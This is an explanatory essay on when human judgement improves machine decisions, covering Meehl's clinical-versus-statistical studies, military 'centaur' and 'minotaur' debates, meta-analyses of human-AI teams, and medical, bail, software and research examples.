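The psychologist Paul Meehl compared statistical predictions with expert judgement in a 1954 book and found that the statistical predictions were almost always at least as good. He also gave the best-known example of how a person might do better. Suppose Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Someone who knows about the leg can confidently predict that he will stay at home, while a model that doesn't include it will still put his chance of going at 90%.

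This cannot happen in chess, because the position and the record of the game contain every relevant fact. Outside games, the obvious reply is to include the broken leg in the machine's data. Meehl assumed in his comparison that the expert and the formula had the same information, and computers can now use far more information than they could in 1954. Recht notes that language models can process detailed health records.

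But nobody can list every possible surprise in advance. The professor might have a sick child or a burst pipe, and each of these happens too rarely for a statistical table to show its effect. A person can work out from general knowledge what a broken leg means for a trip to the cinema. A language model may be able to do so too if someone tells it about the leg, in which case the person's only advantage is having noticed it.

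People also tend to see "broken legs", the rare facts that justify overriding a model, where there are none. Behavioral Scientist describes this as a common failing in fields from psychiatric diagnosis to freestyle chess, where players have spoiled strong positions by ignoring their engines.

Meehl's answer was to count how often an expert had been right in the past when he said that a case was different. The professor's example shows how often the expert needs to be right. Suppose Glotz never goes out with a broken leg and otherwise goes out on 90% of Fridays. When the expert notices a real broken leg, he turns a wrong prediction into a correct one. If he imagines the broken leg, he replaces a prediction that is right 90% of the time with one that is right 10% of the time, which loses 0.8 correct predictions on average. His exceptions therefore improve accuracy overall only if more than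 0.8 / 1.8, or about 44%, of them are real.

| How often the model is right in ordinary cases | Share of exceptions that must be real |
|---|---|
| 60% | 17% |
| 90% | 44% |
| 99% | 49% |

An expert can therefore be wrong about most of his exceptions and still help, but real exceptions are rare, so he can raise few false alarms. If the professor breaks a leg before five Fridays in a thousand and the expert notices every time, the expert helps only if he raises no more than about six false alarms on the other 995.

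A review of 136 comparisons, published in 2000, suggests that experts don't usually gain much from spotting exceptions. Recht reports that mechanical methods were clearly better in 46% of the comparisons and about as good in 48%, while experts were clearly better in fewer than 6%. But these studies compared experts alone with formulas alone. An expert who follows the formula except when he sees a plaster cast might do better than either.

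### When conditions change

The checkers proof relies on compulsory captures, so it would no longer apply if players could decline them. Everyone would know about that rule change, but outside games, conditions can change without any announcement. Recht notes that technology companies constantly retrain their prediction systems to keep them accurate, while some medical risk scores go unchanged for decades even though they become ineffective within years.

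Opponents can also change conditions on purpose. The people who beat KataGo steered it into positions it had rarely encountered, while staying within the fixed rules of Go. A fraudster or an enemy army has many more options. *War Elephants* (2024), which compares military AI to elephants and their handlers, argues that people can supply insight from outside a machine's training context, so a team of people and machines can adapt faster than a machine alone.

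But a person's experience also comes from the past. Recht observes that when new cases are completely unlike earlier ones, the expert and the statistician are both stuck. A professional can keep an outdated habit for a whole career, whereas engineers may retrain a model in a week. An enemy who learns that operators override the machine whenever something looks strange can deliberately make things look strange to trigger an override.

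This objection therefore supports human involvement only where a person is likely to notice a change before the machine's maintainers do, and knows how to respond. The amateurs who understood KataGo's weakness met both conditions.

### How anyone would know that the machine is good enough

Without a proof, the only way to show that a machine rarely makes mistakes is to check many of its decisions. If its error rate is *e*, the chance that it makes no errors in *n* independent decisions is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. For an error rate of 0.1%, this chance falls to 5% after about 3,000 decisions. A tester who wants to be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1% therefore needs about 3,000 cases with no errors.

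Chess engines can play thousands of games in a short time, but testing whether human judgement adds value to a machine's parole decisions would take years. Suppose a parole board decides 1,000 cases a year and has to wait three years to see whether each person reoffends. A test using three years of cases would take six years, and conditions may have changed by the time it ends. It would also cover only the people the board released, because nobody learns what the others would have done. Wars are too few and too different from one another for a test of this kind.

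In *AI* (2023), a U.S. Army War College podcast discussion, Monash University philosopher Robert Sparrow described an informal test of people's confidence in machines. When people said that machines would outperform humans in war, he asked whether they would build the next submarines with no room for a crew. Hardly anyone would. Such caution is reasonable, because a navy keeps its submarines for decades and cannot easily add crew space later.

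Doubts about a machine don't show that a person would do better. If results are too slow or too few to test the machine, they can't test the person's overrides either. A good compromise is to supervise a new system closely and intervene less as its record grows, but this is possible only where feedback is quick.

*Weak Human, Strong Force* (Phillips-Levine, Kanaan and colleagues, 2022) describes the F-16 fighter's automatic ground collision avoidance system, which takes control if the aircraft is about to hit the ground. Early versions sometimes pulled up for no reason, and many pilots switched the system off. Pilots notice a needless pull-up at once, so the developers had plenty of errors to learn from. The system later became reliable, but the pilots' trust lagged behind the evidence, and the Air Force needed several policy mandates and a change of personnel before pilots left it on during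 most missions.

A person can also serve as insurance against failures that no test has revealed, but only if they keep their skills. Sparrow doubts that human generals would stay competent if machines made the decisions in every real war.

### Centaurs and minotaurs

Military writers have argued about the chess comparison for more than a decade. Breaking Defense (2015) reports a speech in which Robert Work, then US Deputy Secretary of Defense, said that Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov mattered less than the two amateurs' win in the 2005 freestyle tournament. He offered their success as a model for the armed forces.

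Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who had helped write the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, made the case in more detail. His *The Human Element in Robotic Warfare* (2015) gave two reasons to combine people with machines: teams played better chess than people or engines alone, and machine intelligence is "brittle". It can outperform people at a narrow task, but often fails badly in situations its designers did not plan for, while people can adapt. That November, his *Human-Machine Combat Teaming* (2015) predicted that teams would also be best in combat.

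He called this "centaur warfighting", after the mythical creature with a man's upper body and a horse's legs. One of his examples was an American gun that uses radar and a computer to shoot down incoming rockets and shells. It can find and destroy a target by itself, but the rules for its use require a person to authorise it to fire, to reduce the risk of hitting friendly forces.

The chess part of Scharre's case was already weak in 2015, since human-machine teams had held only a small and uncertain lead over engines in the previous year's freestyle tournament. By 2023 he had abandoned that part. In his podcast discussion with Sparrow, he said that a human partner in chess "just gets in the way". He added that Kasparov now preferred the image of a shepherd, who chooses the right program for each job and doesn't try to improve its moves.

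Sparrow and Henschke (2023), in *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs*, accept that people and machines will fight together but expect the machines to be in charge. A minotaur has a bull's head and a man's body. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Machines are already good at much of the mental work of war, such as identifying targets and deciding which to attack first.
2. Robots are still bad at much of the physical work, such as loading guns, clearing buildings and repairing ships' engines.
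3. It is therefore often easier to replace the person who gives the orders than the people who carry them out.
4. Forces that do this will react faster and win more often, so their rivals will have to do the same.

They point to Amazon's warehouses, where software tells workers what to collect and where to find it. The software assigns goods to whatever location saves time, so workers could not find them without it.

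This can happen without an army formally putting a machine in command. A soldier whose headset marks people as threats, and is usually right, will seldom contradict it, and doing so may endanger the rest of the unit. Sparrow and Henschke suspect that the operators of the anti-rocket gun seldom refuse to fire when the machine selects a target. If they are right, the gun, which Scharre gives as an example of a centaur, is already a minotaur.

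Sparrow and Henschke's argument is weakest where it assumes that success at identifying targets will extend to command. War on the Rocks attributes AI's success in computer strategy games to better command and control, since the programs had the same units as their human opponents. It also notes that these games are vastly simpler than the real world. Sparrow and Henschke agree that military simulations do not yet represent weapons and terrain accurately enough. But people may defer to a machine's command decisions before those decisions are better than their own.

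Both sides accept that the time available matters greatly. Barry, Metcalf and Wilcox, writing for the Modern War Institute, say that a human partner in chess adds nothing with only 30 to 60 seconds per move. Cowen had said this about games with 30 or 60 seconds in total, so the exact limit is uncertain. Either way, someone who must decide whether to shoot down a rocket has no time to investigate a machine's mistake. In 80,000 Hours, Scharre himself says that war may eventually become too fast for people to manage, although this could take decades.

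The Modern War Institute also describes Lavender, an Israeli system that estimated how likely nearly every individual in Gaza was to belong to a terrorist group. When the estimate reached 90%, an analyst reviewed the case before an attack. The reviews took 20 seconds on average, and the analyst often checked only that the target was a man. Even if the estimates were accurate, about one in ten people at the threshold would not have been members. The analysts had almost no chance of finding the system's serious errors. A person can therefore add almost nothing to a machine's decisions even when the machine is far from perfect.

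When there is no time to intervene, people can still decide in advance where an anti-rocket gun may fire, what it may target and when to switch it on. Phillips-Levine and colleagues also distinguish between fast tactical systems, which operators may have to trust, and slower work such as intelligence analysis. They imagine an AI system that detects refinery closures and delayed oil tankers in a hostile country and infers that its government is preparing economic blackmail. An analyst would have time to ask whether a storm or a strike could explain the delays.

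Scharre's case is therefore narrower but stronger. Chess results no longer support his prediction about combat, but machines may still fail in unfamiliar conditions, where a person with enough time and knowledge may be able to help. Sparrow and Henschke's argument is most persuasive for fast decisions about clearly identifiable targets, and much less persuasive for strategy, where there is more time and less evidence that machines do better.

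*AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) objects that the centaur image, by joining the person and the machine into one creature, hides that the machine can act independently and that people are responsible for handling it carefully. The paper proposes thinking of people as handlers instead.

### Reasons that do not depend on accuracy

Scharre's later position relies less on performance. He told Sparrow that some tasks may belong to people because machines *should not* do them, even if they could. Heller (2023), an international lawyer, discusses several such arguments about weapons, including that only people have morality, can suffer, take risks and can kill with dignity. Some of these arguments, but not all, may still support involving a person who can't improve a machine's decision.

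**Responsibility.** Stanford News' *In Drell Lecture, speaker calls for ethics and humanity as militaries expand* quotes Scharre as saying that an autonomous weapon is no more a legal agent than a rifle. Someone else has to answer for what it does, but that person need not be able to override it. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) describes how F/A-18 fighter pilots keep their hands off the controls during a catapult launch from an aircraft carrier. The pilots remain responsible even though the computer flies more safely than they would.

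It is fair to hold someone responsible for an outcome only if they had some control over it. An analyst with 20 seconds per case has very little. The commanders who set the threshold and the time for review have much more, so it makes more sense to hold them responsible.

Blaming the person who makes the final decision can also make his decisions worse. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022) considers a judge who knows something reassuring about a defendant that an algorithm doesn't. If the algorithm recommends jail, the judge may follow it despite what he knows, because he fears the consequences for himself if he releases the man and something goes wrong.

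Only the people who will bear the consequences of a decision can consent to it, so a supervisor cannot consent for them. A doctor who cannot improve a machine's diagnosis can still explain the options and ask what the patient wants. The patient's answer may change which treatment is best, because it changes the goal of treatment.

Soldiers consent in a more general way when they enlist. Sparrow and Henschke consider the objection that a machine commander would treat soldiers merely as tools, or hold arbitrary power over them because it cannot exchange reasons with them. They reply that human commanders also send soldiers to their deaths, sometimes for reasons the soldiers would not accept. Still, someone who agreed to obey officers hasn't necessarily agreed to obey a machine, and Sparrow asks why anyone would join an army on those terms. Having an officer pass on the machine's orders doesn't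 solve this problem unless the officer can question or refuse them.

Someone who would contribute nothing by reviewing every decision can still be valuable when people appeal. Suppose a parole tool like Burgess's rejects a prisoner partly because his file says he never held a job, and he appeals with old payslips. The official who hears the appeal may be no good at predicting crime, but he can check the payslips, correct the file and run the calculation again. He doesn't need to know which files contain errors, because the prisoner has told him where to look.

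If the prisoner instead argues that employment shouldn't count at all, rerunning the calculation won't answer him. He needs a hearing from someone with the authority to change the rule. An official who must always confirm the machine's decision can't help him in either case.

Some people believe that only a person should decide to take a life, however good the machine's record is. An official who approves every recommendation without thinking doesn't meet this requirement. The person must be free to disagree with the machine, and will sometimes be wrong to do so. If the machine is more accurate, insisting on a real human decision could mean that more innocent people die.

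Sparrow and Henschke see this as a conflict between respect for persons and concern for consequences, and they do not claim to resolve it. Sparrow does insist that no country should start a war because a machine has chosen the moment to strike.

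## What humans add to machine decisions outside games

To measure what a person adds to a machine's decisions, researchers need to test the person alone, the machine alone, and the two together on the same cases. Like the chess tournaments, many experiments outside games did not test the machine alone.

In *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested RaDaR, a large language model trained on rare diseases. In their trial, 76 physicians each diagnosed five cases from their own specialty. The group that could only search the internet got 28.0% of the diagnoses right, while the group that could also consult RaDaR got 49.4%. Both groups had scored below 14% before they had any help.

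This is a large improvement, and it matters to a hospital that has already decided to leave diagnosis to physicians. But the trial compared only groups of physicians, so it cannot show what they added to RaDaR. The physicians added about nine percentage points if RaDaR alone would have got 40% of these cases right, but lowered accuracy by about eleven if it would have got 60% right.

Researchers often use "augmentation" to mean that a person does better with a machine's help than without it, and reserve "synergy" for a team that does better than either member would alone. When the machine is the stronger partner, synergy means that the person's marginal contribution is positive. When the person is stronger, a team can beat the machine and still do worse than the person would alone.

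### People against formulas

The oldest studies have the opposite gap, because they compared experts with formulas but did not test the two working together. Meehl's 1954 book collected twenty such comparisons, including predictions of how well students would do in their courses, how psychiatric patients would fare after electroshock therapy and which prisoners would violate parole. Behavioral Scientist reports that the statistical method won or tied in all but one, and that Meehl was generous in giving that one to the experts. The 2000 review of 136 comparisons found much the same.

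Experts could be given the formula's answer, but they might not use it. Berkeley Dietvorst and his colleagues asked participants to predict how well MBA students would do, using undergraduate scores, interview ratings and work experience. During practice, the participants saw that an algorithm's answers were generally far better than their own. They could then use the algorithm for the real predictions, and would earn more if they were accurate. Most of them didn't use it, and lost money as a result.

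The researchers suggested that the participants had paid more attention to the algorithm's seemingly stupid mistakes than to their own more frequent ones. Psychologists call this reluctance to rely on algorithms "algorithm aversion". It makes people override correct answers too often, and a person reviewing an accurate machine can do this only a few times before the results are worse than the machine's alone.

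### What 106 experiments found

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled experiments that had measured how well people did alone, how well AI did alone, and how well the two did together. They found 5,126 papers from January 2020 to June 2023 and kept 74, which reported 106 experiments and 370 comparisons. They compared each human-AI team with the person alone, and then with whichever partner did better alone.

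The differences are given as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores are spread. If scores follow a bell curve, a *g* of 0.64 means about 74% of teams score above the average unaided person.

| Comparison | Average *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Team against the person alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
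| Team against the better partner | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, when choosing between fixed options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, when creating something open-ended | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The same, when the person was the stronger partner | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, when the AI was the stronger partner | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

Teams of a person and an AI usually beat the person working alone, but on average they did worse than the better of the two working alone. Adding a person to a stronger AI lowered the results by about half a standard deviation, while teams in which the person was stronger did better than either partner alone.

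Vaccaro and colleagues describe the work of one group of researchers who used the same experimental design for several tasks, with AI systems that were equally accurate on each. Two of the tasks had very different results from each other.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Team | Person's marginal contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | −4 points |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% | +17 points |

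Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesise that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the machine. This fits the two tasks, but in the simulated chess teams, a far stronger player was hardly any better at choosing between its partners' moves, so skill at a task may not be enough to judge whose decision to trust.

The result for creative work is less certain. It rests on 34 comparisons, and the average gain could easily be zero, although creative tasks did clearly better than decision tasks. The researchers suspect that people supply the idea for a picture or a document while the AI fills in the routine parts. In most decision tasks, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then chose between the two.

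In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final choice after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments assigned the person and the AI separate parts of the task in advance. On average, these teams did slightly better than either the person or the AI alone, but the average comes from just four comparisons, so the difference could be due to chance. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference, although researchers had put a great deal of work into both.

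The results also varied greatly. The researchers attribute almost 98% of the variation in the comparison with the better partner to something other than sampling error, so the average of −0.23 is a poor guide to any particular team's result.

### Newer systems, similar results

All these studies predate mid-2023, and most used older kinds of AI. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on how people can supervise AI systems, notes that the studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall gain or loss. Teams may have been improving, or the recent studies may have been too few to detect a loss.

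Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) report in *AutoAnalysis* on a much larger set of newer experiments, which used generative AI (AI that produces text or images). The set has 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, almost none of which were in their earlier review. Teams again did better than people alone, by an average *g* of 0.53, but worse than the better partner alone, by 0.35. That loss fell to 0.20 when the researchers left out eight unusual experiments. Both estimates of the loss are compatible with the earlier 0.23, so teams have not clearly got better or worse.

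The comparison with the better partner comes from only 54 of the 451 experiments, because researchers never tested the AI alone in the others. Nobody can calculate what the person added in roughly seven in eight experiments. The 54 may also differ from the rest, perhaps because researchers are more likely to test the AI alone when they expect it to do well.

Some details differ from the earlier review. Teams did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, compared with both people alone and the better partner alone. People also gained more from an AI that explained its answers, which had made no significant difference before. The researchers tested many such factors without correcting for the number of tests, and they treat these results as ideas for future experiments. The analysis covers only peer-reviewed papers, which appear some time after the experiments,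 so it provides little evidence about the newest systems.

### Doctors who see the machine's answer

Some of the best comparisons of humans, machines and the two together come from medicine. In a 2024 trial by Ethan Goh, Robert Gallo and their colleagues, physicians who could use GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, did not diagnose written cases significantly better than physicians with ordinary reference sources. GPT-4 alone did significantly better than the physicians who used it. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a second trial from the same group, in which GPT-4 improved physicians' decisions about how to care for patients but slowed them down. The physicians who used GPT-4 in that trial did not clearly beat GPT-4 alone.

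One explanation was that the physicians didn't know how to use the program. Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested this in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026). They instructed GPT-4 to analyse each case, compare its conclusions with the physician's, point out disagreements, comment on each diagnosis and discuss the case. Some of the 70 physicians saw GPT-4's analysis first. The others answered with conventional resources, then saw the analysis and could change their answers.

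| Who worked on the case | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with conventional resources | 75% |
| Physicians who answered first, then saw the AI's analysis | 82% |
| Physicians who saw the AI's analysis first | 85% |
| The AI alone | 87% |

The new design helped the physicians much more than ordinary access to GPT-4 had in the earlier trial, which used the same cases and scoring. But they still scored two or five percentage points lower than the AI alone. Neither gap was statistically significant, so the physicians may have done no harm or even helped a little. The researchers had planned the trial to detect differences of about ten points, so it would usually miss a real effect of two points.

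Among the physicians who answered first, the AI's analysis raised the score for the final diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and lowered it in 12. The increases totalled 102 points and the decreases 13. This is a good result for physicians who would otherwise have worked alone, but it doesn't show how often they rejected something the AI had got right.

#### How often overrides helped

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 physicians from 21 countries 16 multiple-choice questions each about skin conditions. Each physician answered alone, then saw an AI system's answer with passages from the guidelines or textbook it cited. The physician then judged whether each passage supported the AI's answer and decided whether to change their own.

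The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, but according to the paper they did no better than the AI alone. The paper's counts can be used to calculate how far they fell short.

| Who was right before the physician saw the AI's answer | Decisions | Physician right in the end | Right if the physician had always accepted the AI's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 473 | 467 | 473 |
| Only the AI | 171 | 110 | 171 |
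| Only the physician | 48 | 31 | 0 |
| Neither | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 736 | 608 (82.6%) | 644 (87.5%) |

The AI was wrong in 92 decisions, and the physicians ended with the right answer in 31 of them (34%). It was right in 644, and they ended with a wrong answer in 67 of those (10%). Their marginal contribution was therefore 31 − 67 = −36 decisions, or −4.9 percentage points. They would have broken even if they had rejected only 31 correct answers, less than half as many as they did.

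They also knew things the AI didn't. If they had overruled it only in the 48 cases where they alone were right, the team would have scored 94.0%, 6.5 points better than the AI, but they would have needed a way to recognise those cases.

When physicians had the right answer and the AI did not, they kept theirs 23 times out of 25 if none of the passages the AI cited seemed to support the AI's answer. If at least one did, they kept theirs only 8 times out of 23. A passage can be about the right disease or drug without showing that the answer is correct, and the physicians often did not notice when this was the case.

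Even when the AI's citations looked weak, the physicians would have done better on average to accept its answer than to overrule it. Among the cases where no passage seemed to support the AI's answer and only one of the two was right, the AI was right in 50 and the physician in 25.

Machine help can also make people more confident in their mistakes, which leaves them with little reason to investigate further. In the rare-disease trial, physicians who used RaDaR gave a high confidence rating to 66% of their wrong diagnoses, compared with 27% for those who only searched the internet. *AI Consilium* also describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, even when the AI showed them a visual explanation.

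#### The case for leaving the doctor out

Some writers now argue that doctors should leave certain decisions entirely to machines. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) reports on an essay by the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors, published in the medical journal JAMA in August 2026. They predict that by 2030 AI could be ready to do some clinical tasks without supervision, and that adding physicians to correct its errors is "likely to worsen rather than improve AI performance".

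They draw on the 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues and on a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, which found that teams of physicians and AI did not outperform the AI alone. They also say that about 75% of studies of algorithm aversion have found it, and that it is strongest among highly trained experts. They suggest that medicine may follow chess, where they say engines had overtaken the best human-machine teams by 2017. The comparison with chess is weaker evidence than the clinical studies because the 2017 freestyle tournament was a single event.

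Their evidence that AI is better than physicians is often one-sided. In one study they cite, an AI system reached the right diagnosis about four times as often as physicians, but the physicians had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet. Two of the co-authors also have a financial interest in the question. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an AI health company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI.

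A more basic problem is that most of the evidence comes from written or simulated cases, as the essay acknowledges. In a written case, somebody has already examined the patient and decided what to record, so a doctor loses what might be their main advantage, which is noticing that the patient looks frightened, smells of alcohol or is taking a relative's pills. AI systems are also getting better at gathering information from patients. In 159 simulated consultations, physician raters judged that a Google system elicited the patient's complaints well in 97% of cases, compared with 50% for physicians. But the patients were played from scripts, so the physicians had no chance to notice anything the scripts left out.

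The American Medical Association and the American College of Physicians still hold that AI should assist doctors, not replace them. The trials don't support this position for accuracy on written multiple-choice questions or case summaries, but they don't settle whether a doctor in the room with the patient would add something.

Leaving doctors out could also be hard to reverse. The JAMA essay mentions that endoscopists who had used AI during colonoscopies became less proficient. If this happens widely, a hospital that wants to bring back human review may find its doctors have become worse at it.

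### Bail decisions and missing outcomes

A judge deciding on bail chooses whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. Many courts give the judge a computer's estimate of the risk that the defendant will miss the court date or commit a crime. It is much harder to tell whether judges improve on such tools than whether doctors do, because, as with parole, nobody learns what jailed defendants would have done if released.

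Suppose a tool assesses 1,000 defendants and recommends releasing 800 and holding 200. The judge releases 50 of those 200, and 15 of them miss court or commit a crime, so the overrides have a measurable failure rate of 30%. Whether that rate is good depends, as it does for parole, on how much worse the court considers a failure than holding someone needlessly.

The judge also holds 80 people whom the tool would have released, and the court's records can't show how many of them would have failed. If they were like the other defendants the tool rated safe, perhaps 10% would have failed, and the judge jailed 72 people needlessly to prevent eight failures. If the judge noticed a real risk that the tool missed, and 60% would have failed, the same decision prevented 48 failures and jailed 32 people needlessly.

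The gap also affects what judges learn. Judges who wrongly release someone will probably hear about it, perhaps on the news, but they never get any evidence that they wrongly jailed someone. Even a conscientious judge may therefore become too ready to overrule a tool that recommends release.

#### Borrowing outcomes from a more lenient judge

Researchers can recover some of the missing outcomes if a court assigns cases to judges at random, because the judges then see similar defendants on average. Suppose two judges handle 1,000 defendants each. The lenient judge releases 900, of whom 90 fail, and the strict judge releases 800, of whom 70 fail. If the strict judge jails everyone the lenient judge would jail, plus another 100 people, then jailing those 100 prevents 20 failures.

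The researchers can then compare a tool with the strict judge. They have the tool pick the 100 defendants with the highest predicted risk from the 900 the lenient judge released, whose outcomes they know. If 40 of those 100 failed, jailing them could have prevented 40 failures, while the strict judge prevented 20 by jailing the same number of extra people.

This method comes close to testing the tool alone, but it depends on strong assumptions, including that judges agree about who is most dangerous, even if they draw the line in different places. In practice, a strict judge sometimes releases a person whom a lenient colleague would jail. The method also cannot measure how the tool would do with the people whom even the lenient judge jailed.

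Counting all errors equally may hide the best reason to involve a judge. Vaccaro and colleagues say that in bail decisions, rare errors can be extremely harmful, so it may be worth including people who reduce those errors even if the machine is more accurate on average.

But rare errors are also the hardest to measure. Suppose two in every 1,000 people released on a tool's advice commit a very serious crime, and a judge's review would cut this to one. To have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, a study would need about 23,500 releases with the judge's review and as many without it. Few courts could finish such a study before the law, the tool or the judges changed.

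### Long tasks in software and research

A computer program or a research paper is the result of many decisions in a row, and one bad decision can ruin the rest. This makes good human review more valuable and bad review more harmful. If a machine must get 20 steps right and has an independent 98% chance of getting each one right, it will succeed about 67% of the time.

| Human review of each step | Chance that all 20 steps are right |
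|---|---|
| None | 67% |
| Corrects half the errors, never spoils a correct step | 82% |
| Corrects half the errors, spoils 0.5% of correct steps | 74% |
| Corrects half the errors, spoils 3% of correct steps | 45% |

The break-even point is about 1.0% of correct steps, the same as for a single decision. The careful reviewer in the second row would improve a single decision by only one percentage point but improves the whole task by 15 points. The reviewer in the last row would make a single decision about two points worse but makes the whole task 22 points worse.

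In software, some of these mistakes are easy to catch. Programmers write automatic tests that run the program and check the results, often within minutes. If a person replaces a correct line of code with a wrong one, a test may fail before the mistake does any harm. A programmer can therefore try an override and undo it, while a surgeon or a judge usually cannot. But tests check only what somebody thought to test. A program can pass all of them and still do something its users never wanted, and often only a person who knows the users will notice.

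Research seldom has a check as quick as an automatic test. In *AutoAnalysis*, for example, AI agents carried out nearly every stage of a review of human-AI teams. They examined the titles and abstracts of 15,495 papers, selected 2,403 to read in full, kept 420 and copied out the numbers. Three people chose the question, wrote the rules in advance, and checked and corrected the agents' work while developing the system. Once the system was developed, they checked 30 papers at each stage.

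A second AI agent, built on a model from a different company, also checked 30 papers at each stage. It agreed with 90% of the decisions about abstracts, and the disagreements concerned borderline papers. At the same rate, the two agents would disagree about roughly 1,500 of all the abstracts. The second agent found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes in the 30 papers whose numbers it checked. This gives 95% confidence that fewer than about 10% of papers contain such an error, which still allows for up to 40 among the 420.

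Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that their own checks were small, that an early mistake affects everything after it, and that AI models from different companies may make the same errors. The results are similar to their 2024 results, which they collected themselves from almost entirely different studies. This suggests that the agents did not get the overall pattern badly wrong, although it can't confirm any particular number.

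Nobody knows how much the three researchers' checks improved the result, because nobody ran the same review without them. To measure this, experimenters could give several copies of the system the same question, let people intervene in half of them, and have independent experts check all the results. This would be expensive for a review of 420 papers and close to impossible for a research project that lasts years.

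*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) argues that a team of researchers and AI systems should decide in advance which partner has proved better at each part of the work, which has information the other lacks, when to accept the AI's recommendation without review, and when an experiment should settle a disagreement. The team should also decide when to collect both opinions before either partner sees the other's, because an AI system may add little independent information.

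Everett and colleagues' trial shows how easily that independence can disappear. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list of diagnoses included all three of the physician's initial suggestions only 3% of the time when the AI went first, but 48% of the time when the physician went first and the AI could see the answers. An AI system that repeats a person's ideas can seem to confirm them without providing any new evidence.

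### Where human help can be tested

People could track the decline of human help in chess over about twenty years because games give quick results, the whole position is visible, and the rules are fixed. Other fields differ in how quickly people learn whether a decision was right, what information people have that the machine lacks, and how fast the task changes.

| Field | Feedback on decisions | What the person may know | How the task changes |
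|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | Days to years | What the patient says, shows or hides | Slowly for most diseases, faster for treatments |
| Bail | Only for people who are released | What happens in the courtroom | With laws, policing and the local population |
| Software | Minutes for whatever the tests cover | What users want and managers will accept | With every new feature |
| Research | Months to years, and sometimes never | Why the question matters, and unpublished results | With every new question |

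Private knowledge gives people something to add, but without feedback nobody can tell whether they use it well. Judges deciding bail have a great deal of private knowledge but get poor feedback. A judge may notice a supportive family in the courtroom, but may also mistake a nervous defendant for a dishonest one, and could keep making that mistake for an entire career without finding out.

Humans have a better chance of making a lasting contribution in software. A programmer who knows what users want can state it, let the machine write the code, and use the tests to check that nothing else has broken. In *AutoAnalysis*, this kind of division of labour was associated with better results. The programmer's contribution becomes less useful if the machine learns to find out what users want by asking them.

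Feedback on a diagnosis can be very slow. Chen and colleagues cite an average wait of 6.2 years before a patient with a rare disease gets a confirmed diagnosis, and a hospital may have replaced its AI system several times by then. Feedback is faster for common conditions, because a biopsy or a blood test often gives the answer within days.

Hospitals could learn much more from these cases with little effort. They would need to record the doctor's opinion and the machine's before either could influence the other, record the final decision, and compare all three with the diagnosis once it was certain. Chanda and colleagues' records allowed this comparison for 736 decisions about exam-style questions. A large hospital could record as many decisions about real patients within weeks. It could then let its doctors overrule the machine only in the kinds of case where they had usually been right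 to do so.
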